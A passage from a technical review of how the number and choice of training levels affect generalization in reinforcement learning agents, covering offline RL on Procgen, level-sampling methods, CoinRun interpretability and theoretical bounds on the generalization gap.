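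Results on the mixed data were similar. Behavioral cloning's test scores fell in thirteen games, as expected when imitating a worse player, but it still led in nine. A Q-learning method did best in the same four games as before, and a transformer led in Leaper, Maze and Ninja. Behavioral cloning did better than expected, since earlier research on single environments had found that methods using rewards usually beat it when the recorded play is flawed.

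To check their implementations, the researchers also trained and tested the methods on one level at a time. Most methods did about as well as PPO in most games, and with flawed recordings the Q-learning methods matched or beat behavioral cloning in most games. The researchers concluded that these methods struggle with data from many levels. That may be true, but the amount of data per level also differed. The single-level agents had 100,000 recorded episodes of their level, while the main dataset has about 5,000 timesteps per level.

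Mediratta and colleagues cite some support for behavioral cloning outside Procgen. On an existing NetHack dataset of 3 billion timesteps from 100,000 games played by bots, behavioral cloning also beat offline reinforcement learning, so its advantage isn't limited to small sets of levels.

### More levels with the same amount of data

The central experiment kept the dataset at 1M timesteps per game and varied the number of levels from 200 to 100,000. As the number of levels grew, scores on training levels changed little, but scores on new levels rose for all six methods, which narrowed the generalization gap.

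Mediratta and colleagues published these results as curves, without the underlying scores. The last column below uses their set-up to estimate how many different levels appear in the CoinRun recordings. The estimate assumes that the game draws levels at random and that an episode lasts 100 timesteps, the average OpenAI reported, so 1M timesteps contain about 10,000 episodes.

| Levels available | Recorded timesteps per level | Different CoinRun levels in the data (approx.) |
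|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,000 | 200 |
| 400 | 2,500 | 400 |
| 800 | 1,250 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6,300 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 9,500 |

The largest dataset contains far fewer than 100,000 levels because it has too few episodes to cover them. The last step of the sweep is nominally a tenfold increase, but it gives the offline agent only about one and a half times as many levels. In games with longer episodes, the last two datasets both contain even fewer levels. If the curves flatten at the end, this shortage of levels would be enough to explain it, and the flattening would not show whether more levels would help.

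A more serious problem is that the researchers also changed the recorded player, training new PPO agents for each level count on that many levels. An agent trained on 200 levels may follow memorized routes, which are less useful to copy than the more general skills of an agent trained on 10,000. Some of the improvement on new levels may therefore come from better demonstrations rather than from seeing more levels.

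A better-controlled experiment would train one PPO agent on the unbounded level set and record it playing 200, 1,000 and 10,000 levels, so that the same agent produced every dataset. The extra training would take little compute.

### More data from the same levels

In the companion experiment, Mediratta and colleagues kept the 200 levels and increased the expert dataset from 1M to 5M and then 10M timesteps. Training and test scores both rose slightly, and the gap stayed about the same. One PPO agent, trained on the same 200 levels, recorded all the data, so the result isn't confounded by differences between the agents that recorded it.

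The stopping rule differed between dataset sizes, which weakens the comparison. With 1M timesteps, training continued until the score on the validation levels had failed to improve for ten passes over the data. With 5M and 10M, it stopped after three passes. Fewer passes give a network less opportunity to memorize each recording, which should narrow the gap if it has any effect. The difference therefore probably isn't hiding a gap that shrank with more data, though it may have lowered the scores on the larger datasets.

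The extra recordings also contained little new play. The 10M timesteps include about 50,000 for each level, all from the same player. Procgen has no randomness beyond the player's choices, so many of those episodes must be nearly identical. The experiment shows that repeating the same play on the same levels doesn't help, but it didn't test whether 10M timesteps from many different players would.

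A third experiment used ten recorded episodes from every level, so the amount of data grew as the number of levels rose from 200 to 1,000. For behavioral cloning, BCQ and the two transformers, the gap narrowed slightly, much as it had over the same range with the total fixed at 1M timesteps. The gap therefore narrowed whether or not the data per level fell, which suggests that the extra levels are responsible, at least in this range. The online experiments left this unclear because agents with more levels also visited each one less often.

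More passes over the same data can widen the generalization gap. In a smaller study, the researchers trained three of the methods on 398 human demonstrations in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a written instruction. Longer training greatly improved scores on the training instructions, but scores on new instructions began to fall.

### Teams of agents in warehouses and other games

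*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the training data's variety from that of its quantity in games where several agents cooperate. The clearest results come from RWARE, a simulated warehouse where robots fetch and deliver shelves. Each task is one warehouse layout with a given number of robots, and the other three games have similar sets of tasks.

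For each task, the researchers trained a team online and recorded it at regular intervals, so the data include unskilled early play and skilled late play. They then trained three models on the recordings and tested them on held-out tasks without further learning. All three share one network design, but one only imitates the recorded actions, while the other two also use the rewards.

Increasing the number of RWARE training tasks from one to eight improved scores on held-out tasks almost steadily. The best average score was about 5.4 times the average from training on one task. In the other games, the best averages were 3.2, 2.9 and 1.3 times the one-task average. When the researchers added timesteps in RWARE without adding tasks, training scores rose but held-out scores levelled off. Adding tasks also added data, because each task has its own recordings, but this second result makes it unlikely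 that the extra data caused the improvement.

The RWARE training scores fell as the number of tasks grew, while the Procgen training scores hardly changed. Hidaoui and colleagues suspect that the network was too small for so many different warehouses. In support of this, they found that enlarging the network from 116,000 to 13 million parameters, with the data unchanged, raised both training and held-out scores.

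The models that used rewards generally beat the one that only imitated, especially with recordings of mixed quality. This is the opposite of the average result in Procgen. Because the models share a network, this is a fair comparison of learning methods. One exception was a foraging game, where the CQL model got worse as tasks were added. The researchers suggest that the recordings of this game contained too much expert play because the recorded team had mastered it quickly.

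Unlike Procgen levels, these tasks differ in the number of agents as well as the layout. The researchers deliberately chose held-out tasks that differ from the training ones, so the gap between training and held-out scores partly reflects a harder kind of test. The range of one to eight warehouses is also much smaller than Procgen's range of 200 to 10,000 levels. The study agrees with the Procgen result about variety, but it doesn't give a level count that can be compared with Procgen's.

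### Is caution the problem?

Mediratta and colleagues suspect that Q-learning methods do worse than behavioral cloning because they are too strict about avoiding actions that the recorded player didn't take. This may leave them with poor choices on a new level, where no situation exactly matches a recorded one. Behavioral cloning doesn't have this restriction and can use whatever action worked in the most similar recorded situation.

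The FruitBot scores already count against this as a general explanation, since the more cautious method had the smaller gap. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, challenge it with a proof. They measure pessimism as the largest amount by which the agent underestimates any action,

η = max [Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a)],

where Q is the true value of action a in situation s, Q̂ is the agent's estimate, and the maximum covers all recorded situations and all actions.

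The argument concerns situations that are copies of each other, such as the same scene rotated by 90 degrees, where the values of the actions should be the same. If the agent's estimates are equally pessimistic in every copy, and the best correct action has a higher estimated value than the best wrong one by a large enough margin, then a network trained on those estimates will, with high probability, play optimally on new levels too. The required margin depends on the network, the data and how certain the guarantee should be, but not on η, so the agent can be arbitrarily pessimistic.

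The researchers prove that in some problems a mildly pessimistic agent is guaranteed to play worse on new levels than an extremely pessimistic one, because its pessimism differs between copies of the same situation. Recordings can easily produce such differences. For example, a player might both jump and wait at a ledge in one level, but only jump at an identical ledge in another. A pessimistic method would then penalize waiting only at the second ledge.

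To test the theory, Weltevrede and colleagues used a simulated arm with two joints that has to bring its hand to the center of a circle. In training, the shoulder was at one of four points on the circle, a quarter turn apart, and in the test it could be anywhere on the circle. With even pessimism, the test scores stayed close to the best possible once η passed a certain level, including when η was about ten times the highest return. With uneven pessimism, the scores were never higher than with even pessimism, and they fell as η grew.

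The researchers also trained IQL and CQL on recordings from the arm and tried to make the agents act the same way in a scene and its rotated copy. Penalizing the agents for acting differently in the two helped more than just adding rotated copies to the recordings.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and perfect play on the training levels, but CQL played far from perfectly on the training levels of Climber and Heist. Procgen levels are also not rotations of one another. The study doesn't measure the effect of adding levels, because the arm always had four training positions. It does show that caution by itself need not prevent generalization, and it suggests an untested reason why more levels might help Q-learning methods in particular. Accidental differences in what the player tried at similar places could average out over many levels, whereas more recordings of the same habits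 on the same levels would preserve them.

### Practicing inside a learned model

The remaining explanation is that an offline agent can't try actions for itself during training. Mediratta and colleagues think PPO generalizes better because it collects its own data and so encounters a wider range of situations.

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained an offline agent by letting it play inside a world model, a network that predicts the next picture from the last four pictures and actions. They trained the world model on recordings of expert, medium and random play in seven Procgen games. Another network predicts the reward and whether the episode ends. Each imagined episode starts from a recorded picture and lasts a random number of timesteps. Half the time, the algorithm reuses an earlier starting picture, favoring those from which the agent did better than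 it expected. This adapts Prioritized Level Replay, which does the same with real levels.

The resulting agents did considerably better on held-out levels than the existing methods the researchers compared them with. The agents had no new real levels to learn from, so the recordings must have contained more information than those methods could extract. This supports the idea that trying out actions matters. But the agents also had a memory and practiced in a chosen order, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to trying out actions.

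Another Procgen experiment is probably only weak evidence against the same idea. Mediratta and colleagues also trained agents on recordings from the whole of PPO's training, which cover far more situations than the finished agent's play. With up to 10M of these timesteps, all six methods had normalized returns close to zero or below it, even on the 200 training levels. The researchers' explanation is that a sparse sample of PPO's training doesn't cover enough situations. But some of the agents did worse than a policy that can't see the game, on levels for which they had plenty of recordings, and that looks more like a failure to learn than a failure to generalize. Recordings from the whole of training worked well for the warehouse robots, so such data doesn't make learning impossible.

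## What networks learn from few and many levels, and which levels are chosen

Training and test scores show that more levels narrow the generalization gap, but not how the networks learn differently. Some researchers have examined the networks of agents trained on different numbers of levels. Others have kept the number fixed and changed which levels an agent plays, or how often. Both approaches suggest that an agent trained on few levels relies heavily on recognizing the level it is in, and that the number of levels is only a rough measure of how varied a training set is.

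### Inside CoinRun agents

Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a neural network respond to, trained two CoinRun agents on each of seven sets of levels, which ranged in size from 100 to 100,000. They used a variant of IMPALA-CNN with only five convolutional layers. They examined the network's value estimate, the prediction of future reward that PPO uses to judge actions. In CoinRun, this is roughly the estimated chance of reaching the coin.

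The researchers used attribution, which divides the value estimate among the units of a hidden layer. It raises the units' outputs from zero to their actual values in small steps and adds up how much each unit changes the estimate. A unit that responds to coins should raise the estimate, and one that responds to buzzsaws should lower it. They then combined the layer's channels into a few features and looked at the pictures each feature responded to most strongly.

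Their main agent failed only about one level in 200. Its features matched objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The researchers checked that the agent used these features by editing the network to remove them one at a time. Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent failed at buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels instead of 0.37%, and its other failures hardly changed. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it failed at them in 32.20% of levels, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides that feature.

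In contrast, an agent trained on 100 levels had a value estimate that rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had memorized how much time was left. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The Sonic agents that relied on the timer and the clouds had a similar weakness.

Two researchers then independently rated eight features in each agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows averages over the two agents, and the ratings are also averaged over both researchers.

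| Training levels | New levels finished (%) | Gap (points) | Features rated interpretable (%) | Range of the four ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 37.0 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 32.5 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 25.5 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 9.4 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 1.9 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 0.8 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 84 | 70–96 |

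Every agent finished more than 99% of its training levels, so nearly all of the change in the gap comes from better play on new levels. The features became much clearer between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, where the test score also rose most. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, however, the gap shrank by more than 11 points while the features' ratings did not improve, so agents can evidently generalize somewhat better without their features becoming easier for people to understand.

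### The diversity hypothesis

Based on these results, the researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to develop interpretable features of a certain kind if, and only if, its training data are varied enough in that respect. With too little variety, the network can do well by memorizing, so training doesn't favor features that generalize. The researchers regard the other direction, that enough variety leads to interpretable features, as a tendency, because variety can't produce a feature that the task doesn't need.

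The kind of variation matters because CoinRun varies some things much more than others. The generator rearranges objects in every level but uses only a handful of visual patterns, so even a hundred thousand levels vary much more in layout than in appearance. The researchers found interpretable features mainly in the one layer that located objects, while the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorized combinations of colors.

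The researchers also tried to vary the game's appearance more by generating new artwork and adding noise to the images. They hoped this would make another interpretability technique work, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. It still produced only featureless clouds of color. They suspect that an agent can finish CoinRun levels using simple visual shortcuts even when the artwork varies, so the hypothesis may need to be about variety relative to what the task requires.

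The ratings are weak evidence for the hypothesis. They were subjective, and at 100 levels they ranged from 4% to 53%. The raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels, since a smooth value estimate suggests a small training set. The raters also stopped once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. The researchers called the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with more agents and better-blinded raters.

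### Can the network tell which level it is in?

A more objective test is to measure how accurately a simple classifier can identify the training level from the network's internal state. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) ran this test on PPO agents trained on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game. They trained a linear classifier to identify the level from the output of the last layer shared by the policy and the value estimate. The classifier was right 49% of the time using the output for a single picture, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

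The researchers also calculated the mutual information between the level and this layer's output, which measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the level. This mutual information had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalization gap across games and training methods. It also appears in a mathematical bound on the gap, and researchers can estimate it without held-out levels.

Learning to predict rewards encourages a network to recognize levels. Suppose two CoinRun levels begin with nearly the same picture, but the agent usually reaches the coin in one and dies in the other. A network that can't tell them apart does best by predicting the average of the two outcomes. To predict both correctly, it has to use a detail that identifies the level, such as the background. The policy can then use the same detail to select a memorized route.

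If this explanation is right, using separate networks for the policy and the value function should help, and later work supports it. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compared PPO agents that used one shared network with agents that used two. With separate networks, the policy network held 20% less information about which level the agent was playing, and the value network held 35% more.

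A network can't avoid encoding some information about the level. A Procgen maze agent sees the whole layout and needs it to find the cheese, but the layout also identifies the level. Garcin and colleagues prove more generally that even an ideal policy's internal state can reveal something about the level if a certain action is needed more often in some levels than in others. A high classifier score is therefore a warning sign of memorization but doesn't prove it.

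### Choosing levels by how much the agent can still learn

Most agents in this field draw their training levels uniformly at random. *Prioritized Level Replay* changes how often each level comes up, using the errors in the agent's value estimate. If V(s) is the estimate in situation s, the error at one timestep is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward and γ, set to 0.999, slightly discounts later rewards. The error is large when things turn out much better or worse than the network predicted. The score of a level is the average, over the timesteps of the latest episode, of

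|δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …|,

with λ set to 0.95, so errors further ahead count less. Taking the absolute value stops good and bad surprises at different timesteps from canceling out.

When rewards are rare, the score should be highest on levels the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. It should be low on levels the agent has mastered and on levels it cannot yet solve, because the outcome is predictable in both cases.

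In Procgen, the algorithm chose levels by score in 90% of replays and by how long ago the agent last played them in the other 10%. In the score-based replays, a level's weight was its rank to the power of −10, so the second-ranked level had about a thousandth of the weight of the first. These replays almost always used the top level until a new episode changed its score. The other 10% kept the scores up to date by returning to each of the 200 levels roughly once every 2,000 episodes. Using either method alone gave considerably worse results than uniform sampling.

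The researchers followed the usual easy-mode protocol, training ten agents per game on 200 levels and testing them on 100 new ones. Test scores averaged 128.3% of those with uniform sampling, and the improvement was statistically significant in ten of the sixteen games. The table shows raw test scores for six of them.

| Game | Uniform sampling | Prioritized Level Replay |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 10.9 |
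| Plunder | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| Leaper | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Ninja | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Heist | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 5.5 |

BigFish raises the average considerably because its score nearly tripled. The average improvement over the other fifteen games is about 17%. The gap shrank less consistently than the test score rose. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023), a thesis by the method's lead author, reports a significant reduction in the gap in seven of the sixteen games.

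These gains came from the same 200 levels, so the level count alone doesn't determine how well an agent generalizes. Combining the method with UCB-DrAC, which alters the training images, raised the average to 176.4% of the uniform score. With 500 hard levels, the method alone reached 135.0%.

### Why the choice of levels affects the gap

One explanation for why Prioritized Level Replay helps is that a better order of levels speeds up learning, much like the implicit curriculum in ordinary training. Garcin and colleagues found evidence for another explanation, that it tends to avoid levels the network has begun to memorize. When a network has learned to recognize a level, it can predict the outcome accurately, so the level gets a low score and the agent trains on it less often.

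The classifier's accuracy fits this account, falling from 49% with uniform sampling to 35% with sampling by value error. Favoring the levels that were hardest for the classifier to identify lowered its accuracy to 19% and shrank the gap the most, but agents trained this way had the worst final test scores because they learned the training levels poorly.

In another condition, the researchers chose some levels by value error and the rest uniformly at random. Training scores stayed about the same, but the generalization gap and the information about level identity both increased. This suggests that faster learning and reduced memorization are partly separate benefits.

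The effect depends on the game, as BigFish and Maze show. An earlier preprint, *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023), reports that the classifier correctly identified about 80% of BigFish levels with uniform sampling and under 20% with selective sampling. With selective sampling, the gap also shrank and test scores rose. Many BigFish levels look alike, while a few have distinctive backgrounds, and the researchers suggest that the agent plays those few less often under selective sampling. In Maze, every layout is easy to identify. The classifier's accuracy stayed above 80% with every sampling method, and the gap hardly changed. This difference may explain why Prioritized Level Replay nearly tripled the BigFish score but did not improve the Maze score.

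### Can 200 chosen levels replace 400?

Selective sampling changes how often an agent plays each level, but it still uses the whole set. Yang, Yang and Tang (2021) instead trained on a subset in *Active Reinforcement Learning over MDPs*. They trained an agent on a few levels from a pool of 400 CoinRun levels, tested it on the unused ones, and added those where it scored lowest to the training set. They repeated this until the training set contained 200 levels.

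Over 20 runs, agents trained on the chosen 200 levels finished an average of 61.63% of 600 new levels. Agents trained on all 400 levels, for twice as many timesteps, averaged 61.41%. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.81), and the researchers took this as evidence that half the levels and half the training were enough. But this doesn't show that the two training sets work equally well, especially since the worst runs fell more than 13 points below the average.

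Yang and colleagues were also likely to get a close result whichever levels they chose. In the sweep by Cobbe and colleagues, a similar network trained on 500 levels finished only 3.8 percentage points more of the new levels than one trained on 100. Yang and colleagues also trained for only 4M or 8M timesteps, compared with 256M in that sweep, so too little training may have limited their agents more than too few levels did.

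The comparison with 200 randomly chosen levels is more informative. Yang and colleagues report that their selected levels were significantly better (p = 0.0007), but the published figures for the random set are identical to those for the full set of 400, including the figure for the worst run. One row is probably a copying error, so readers can't check the result. The study gives reasonable grounds for testing level selection but little evidence that it works.

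### When different seeds give the same level

Prioritized Level Replay's most striking result was in a MiniGrid game of locked doors and hidden keys. Agents trained with the method on 6,000 levels scored higher on new levels than agents that sampled levels uniformly from the full set of "roughly 4 billion". That figure is probably the number of seeds, which is also about 4 billion in CoinRun. There may be far fewer different levels, because two seeds can produce the same one.

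Suppose a maze is a square grid of rooms, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite corner. It has no loops or closed-off rooms, so exactly one route leads to the goal. With 2 by 2 rooms, the four possible passages form a ring. Exactly one must be blocked to break the loop without closing off a room, so there are only four layouts, no matter how many seeds the generator accepts.

If a generator chooses uniformly among M layouts, the expected number of different layouts in a set of N seeds is

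M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)^N].

| Size of maze | Possible layouts | Possible routes to the goal | Different layouts expected from 200 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 rooms | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 by 3 rooms | 192 | 12 | 124 |
| 4 by 4 rooms | 100,352 | 184 | 200 |

A set of 200 seeds therefore contains 4, 124 or almost exactly 200 different layouts, depending on the size of the maze. There are even fewer different routes to the goal, because many layouts differ only in their dead ends. The 192 layouts with 3 by 3 rooms share just 12 routes. The effective number of distinct levels depends on whether we count layouts or routes, and routes may matter more for an agent that only has to reach the goal.

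Repeated layouts also affect the test. A held-out seed is new, but the level it produces may not be. Imagine an agent that memorizes every training maze of 3 by 3 rooms perfectly and solves only 20% of layouts it hasn't seen. Its expected gap is 80 points multiplied by the chance that a test layout is new:

| Training seeds | Different layouts in the set | Test mazes already seen in training | Gap (points) |
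|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78 | 41% | 47 |
| 200 | 124 | 65% | 28 |
| 500 | 178 | 93% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 191 | 99.5% | 0.4 |

The gap almost disappears by 1,000 seeds, although the agent never gets any better at solving unfamiliar mazes. A sweep over the number of levels would show the same kind of falling curve as for an agent that was learning to generalize. Removing test layouts that also occur in training would distinguish the two agents, because this agent's gap would then stay at 80 points.

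Real games are less extreme. Procgen also varies the artwork, so two seeds with the same layout can still produce different images. In RandomMazes, only the smallest mazes should repeat often, so extra seeds mostly add new large ones.

### Levels with something no other level has

A single level can also add more variety than a hundred others. Suppose one level in 200 contains a certain kind of trap. A random set of 200 levels has about a 37% chance (0.995^200) of containing no such trap, so two sets of the same size can prepare an agent very differently. With 1,000 levels, the chance of missing the trap falls below 1%.

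Even if the set contains one such level, the agent plays it in only about one episode in 200 under uniform sampling. Prioritized Level Replay would select it more often while the agent's predictions there were poor. But if the agent always dies at the trap, the network soon learns to predict failure, and the level's replay priority drops before the agent has learned to get past it. A rare level may help only when the agent has already learned most of the required skills from other levels.

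Generating extra levels doesn't make agents play well on new ones if the generated levels lack the right features. In the 2023 preprint, Garcin and colleagues gave agents 512 MiniGrid levels in which patches of moss and lava were clues to where the goal was. Some methods also generated levels by placing or editing tiles, without preserving these clues. Agents trained with those methods had a small generalization gap but played poorly on both the original training levels and new ones. For their own method, the researchers trained a model on the 512 levels and used it to generate similar ones. Agents trained with this method earned 1.25 times the return of the next-best method on held-out levels.

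## What theory says about the number of levels

Statistical learning theory gives upper bounds on the generalization gap that almost certainly hold for a given number of training examples. For game levels, the simplest bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training levels. But for the networks in the CoinRun and Procgen studies, this bound gives no information until N reaches several million. Other results that take more account of how agents learn help explain why a gap appears, but none predicts how many levels a particular game needs.

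### One policy chosen in advance

Suppose we choose a policy π before drawing any training levels, and returns lie between 0 and 1. The generator then draws N independent random levels, so the policy's expected returns R(π, c) on each level c are also independent. The training score is the average of these N returns, and the test score is the average over all levels the generator can produce.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray by chance. The probability that the training score exceeds the test score by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²). If we accept a small risk δ that the guarantee fails, we can set exp(−2Nt²) equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

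gap ≤ √[ln(1/δ) / (2N)].

For 500 levels and a 5% risk, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0. Dividing by 1,000, twice the number of levels, gives 0.003, and the square root of that gives a bound of about 0.055. Halving this bound takes four times as many levels.

N is the number of levels, because replaying a level doesn't provide another independent draw. A billion timesteps on the same 500 levels would leave the bound at 0.055.

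The formula applies to a trained agent's test score because the policy is fixed before the researcher draws the test levels, but not to its training score, because the policy depends on the training levels. To allow for errors in both directions, we replace ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ). With one episode on each of 100 test levels, the measured score is then within 0.14 of the true score with 95% confidence, and with 10,000 levels it is within 0.014.

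### Choosing a policy after seeing the levels

Training searches many policies for one that scores well on N particular levels, and some policies score well on those levels by luck. Similarly, if a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin flips, at least one will probably get all ten right.

Suppose training can choose from a finite class Π containing |Π| policies. The probability that at least one of them has a gap of t or more is at most |Π| × exp(−2Nt²), the sum of the separate probabilities. Setting this equal to δ gives

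gap ≤ √[(ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)].

This holds for every policy in the class at once, so it holds for whichever one results from training. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives two-sided versions of both formulas.

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidate policies because it depends on the logarithm of that number. At 500 levels, it rises from 0.055 for a single policy to 0.130 for a million. A neural network offers far more candidates. Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN each have roughly 600,000 weights. At 32 bits per weight, each network takes 19.2 million bits and has 2^19,200,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 13.3 million.

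| Training levels | One fixed policy | A million policies | 600,000 weights of 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.290 | 258 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.130 | 115 |
| 4,000 | 0.019 | 0.046 | 41 |
| 16,000 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 8.2 |

When returns lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1, so none of the bounds in the last column guarantees anything. Even at 409,600 levels, the largest fixed set in the CoinRun-Platforms sweep, the bound for a network of this size would be about 4. It drops below 1 only after about 6.7 million levels. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 would take 13.3 million / (2 × 0.05²), or roughly 2.7 billion levels, which is more than half of CoinRun's approximately 4.3 billion seeds.

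### What the 2.7 billion figure means

IMPALA-CNN's gap in CoinRun was already down to 1.8 percentage points with 4,000 training levels, so an agent doesn't necessarily need the billions that the calculation gives. The bound is so much larger because it has to cover even the worst setting of the weights, which PPO evidently doesn't reach. With some settings, an agent would play every training level perfectly and fail on all others.

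For the bound to match IMPALA-CNN's measured gap at 500 levels, the class could contain only about 2^47 policies. Specifying one of them takes about 47 bits, whereas the network takes up 19.2 million bits in memory.

Counting bits is a crude way to measure what a network can learn. Storing the weights in 16 bits would halve the required number of levels, though the agent might play almost identically. Adding weights always loosens the bound, but wider networks generalized better in Procgen. The formula also has no term for the game, so it gives the same answer for CoinRun and RandomMazes, although IMPALA-CNN agents needed 16 times as many levels in RandomMazes to bring the gap below two points.

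For a fixed network, the bound guarantees that the gap will be small if there are enough training levels. The bound shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of levels, but the actual gap may shrink faster or slower over any particular range.

### Separating chance from the agent's choices

An agent's training data change as its policy changes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues handle this by drawing all of an episode's random numbers before it starts. Those numbers and the policy then fully determine the episode, and the distribution of the numbers doesn't depend on the policy. They call this reparameterization, and it lets them use the mathematics of supervised learning.

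A Procgen seed plays much the same role, since it determines nearly everything except the agent's actions. The bounds depend on the number of training episodes, but replaying a seed repeats the same random numbers, so in Procgen the relevant count is the number of levels.

For a policy with m parameters trained on n independent episodes, the main term of their bound is proportional to

β × √(m/n).

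The factor β measures how much a small change in the parameters can change the return. It depends on how smooth the game and the policy are, meaning how much a small difference in the situation can change what happens next. If differences can grow by 10% at every timestep, they can grow almost 14,000-fold over 100 timesteps, so β can become very large in long episodes.

Platform games aren't smooth, because a jump that starts one pixel too late can end in a pit. Wang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to games whose situations change discretely. They also give a bound that doesn't assume smoothness. It replaces the parameter count with a measure of how far training moves a distribution over the weights from one chosen beforehand. The bound is lower for solutions that still work after small random changes to the weights.

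The researchers tested how the parameter count affects the gap in a simple simulation with 128 training episodes. The average gap was 0.204 with 65,600 parameters and 0.418 with 1.1 million. It fell slightly at the first increase in size and only doubled overall, whereas a gap proportional to the square root of the parameter count would have quadrupled. They concede that their bound doesn't explain why very large networks often generalize well.

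They also classify CoinRun's gap as mostly the result of a changed environment, because the test uses different levels. This classification seems wrong, because CoinRun's training and test levels come from the same generator. If each level counts as one sample, the gap is ordinary overfitting to a finite sample.

*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) later extended the theory to agents that see images and face a real change of environment. The agents train with a clean picture and are then tested with altered colors or backgrounds. The bounds suggest that the gap depends most on how much the alteration changes the network's internal description of the scene. This fits the Sonic and Procgen agents that relied on backgrounds, but it concerns the kind of variation in training more than the number of levels.

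### What the policy knows about its training levels

In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) use the amount of information a network has absorbed about its training levels instead of the network's size. They treat a level as a fixed table that gives what the agent will see and the reward it will get for any sequence of actions.

Their example is a gambling game, with numbers added here. The player has ten buttons. One pays out 60% of the time and each of the others 20%, so the best general policy is to keep pressing the good one. Each level fixes in advance which buttons will pay at each step. There is about a 95% chance that at least one button pays at any given step, so an agent that has memorized a level can win about 95% of the time on it. If the agent chose at random among the paying buttons at each step, repeating the same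 presses on a new level wins only about 31% of the time. Training for reward on a single level still favors the memorized sequence over the general policy, which wins about 60% of the time on any level.

With many training levels, the agent first has to work out which one it is playing. Each press gives one of two results, so it takes at least about nine presses to tell 500 levels apart and about 14 to tell 16,000 apart. An agent with a memory and a large enough network could therefore still benefit from memorizing thousands of levels, as long as episodes are much longer than that.

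The information bound says that, for returns between 0 and 1,

size of the average gap ≤ √(2I/N).

I is the mutual information between the training set and the learned policy, or how much the policy reveals about which levels it trained on. The average is over possible training sets. Bertran and colleagues present the formula as a bound on the average size of the gap, which can't be right. A policy chosen before the training levels are drawn has I = 0, which makes the bound zero, but its gap still varies by chance from one training set to another. Its average gap is zero only because positive and negative gaps cancel out.

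The formula shows why adding levels might not help. If an agent memorizes the same amount about every level, I grows in proportion to N and the bound doesn't shrink. The gap is certain to close only if the information per level falls. This requirement is very strict. To guarantee an average gap of 0.05 with 500 levels, the policy would have to reveal less than one bit about the entire training set.

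Nobody seems to have measured I for a game-playing agent. Measuring it would require knowing how the trained policy varies across many training sets. Garcin and colleagues measured something narrower, namely how well a network's internal state identifies the level the agent is playing.

To discourage memorization, Bertran and colleagues divided 500 CoinRun levels into ten groups. Each group had its own policy, built on a shared network, but the agent acted on the average of the ten policies. A strategy that worked in only one group therefore had little influence on play. All the agents used IMPALA-CNN with an LSTM and trained for 256 million timesteps.

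| Agent | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization only | 9.74 | 7.47 | 2.27 |
| With an L2 penalty | 9.56 | 7.49 | 2.07 |
| With an L2 penalty and covered patches of the picture | 9.36 | 7.99 | 1.37 |
| Average of ten policies | 9.54 | 8.23 | 1.31 |
| Trained on unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | 0.09 |

The agent trained on unlimited levels was the best on new levels and the worst on the 500 training levels, as the theory predicts. On training levels that it finished, it took 4.65 timesteps longer on average than the baseline agent, in episodes of about 45 to 50 timesteps. On new levels the average difference was only 1.51 timesteps. The baseline had apparently learned to rush through familiar levels, for example by jumping without checking the landing spot. The differences varied a lot between levels.

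The averaged policy scored 0.24 points higher on new levels than the best of the other 500-level agents. This is only slightly more than the reported uncertainty of either score (0.18 and 0.20), so chance may explain some of it. The experiment supports the account of memorization, but it doesn't test the formula, because the researchers didn't measure information and kept N at 500.

### When a modest number of environments can suffice

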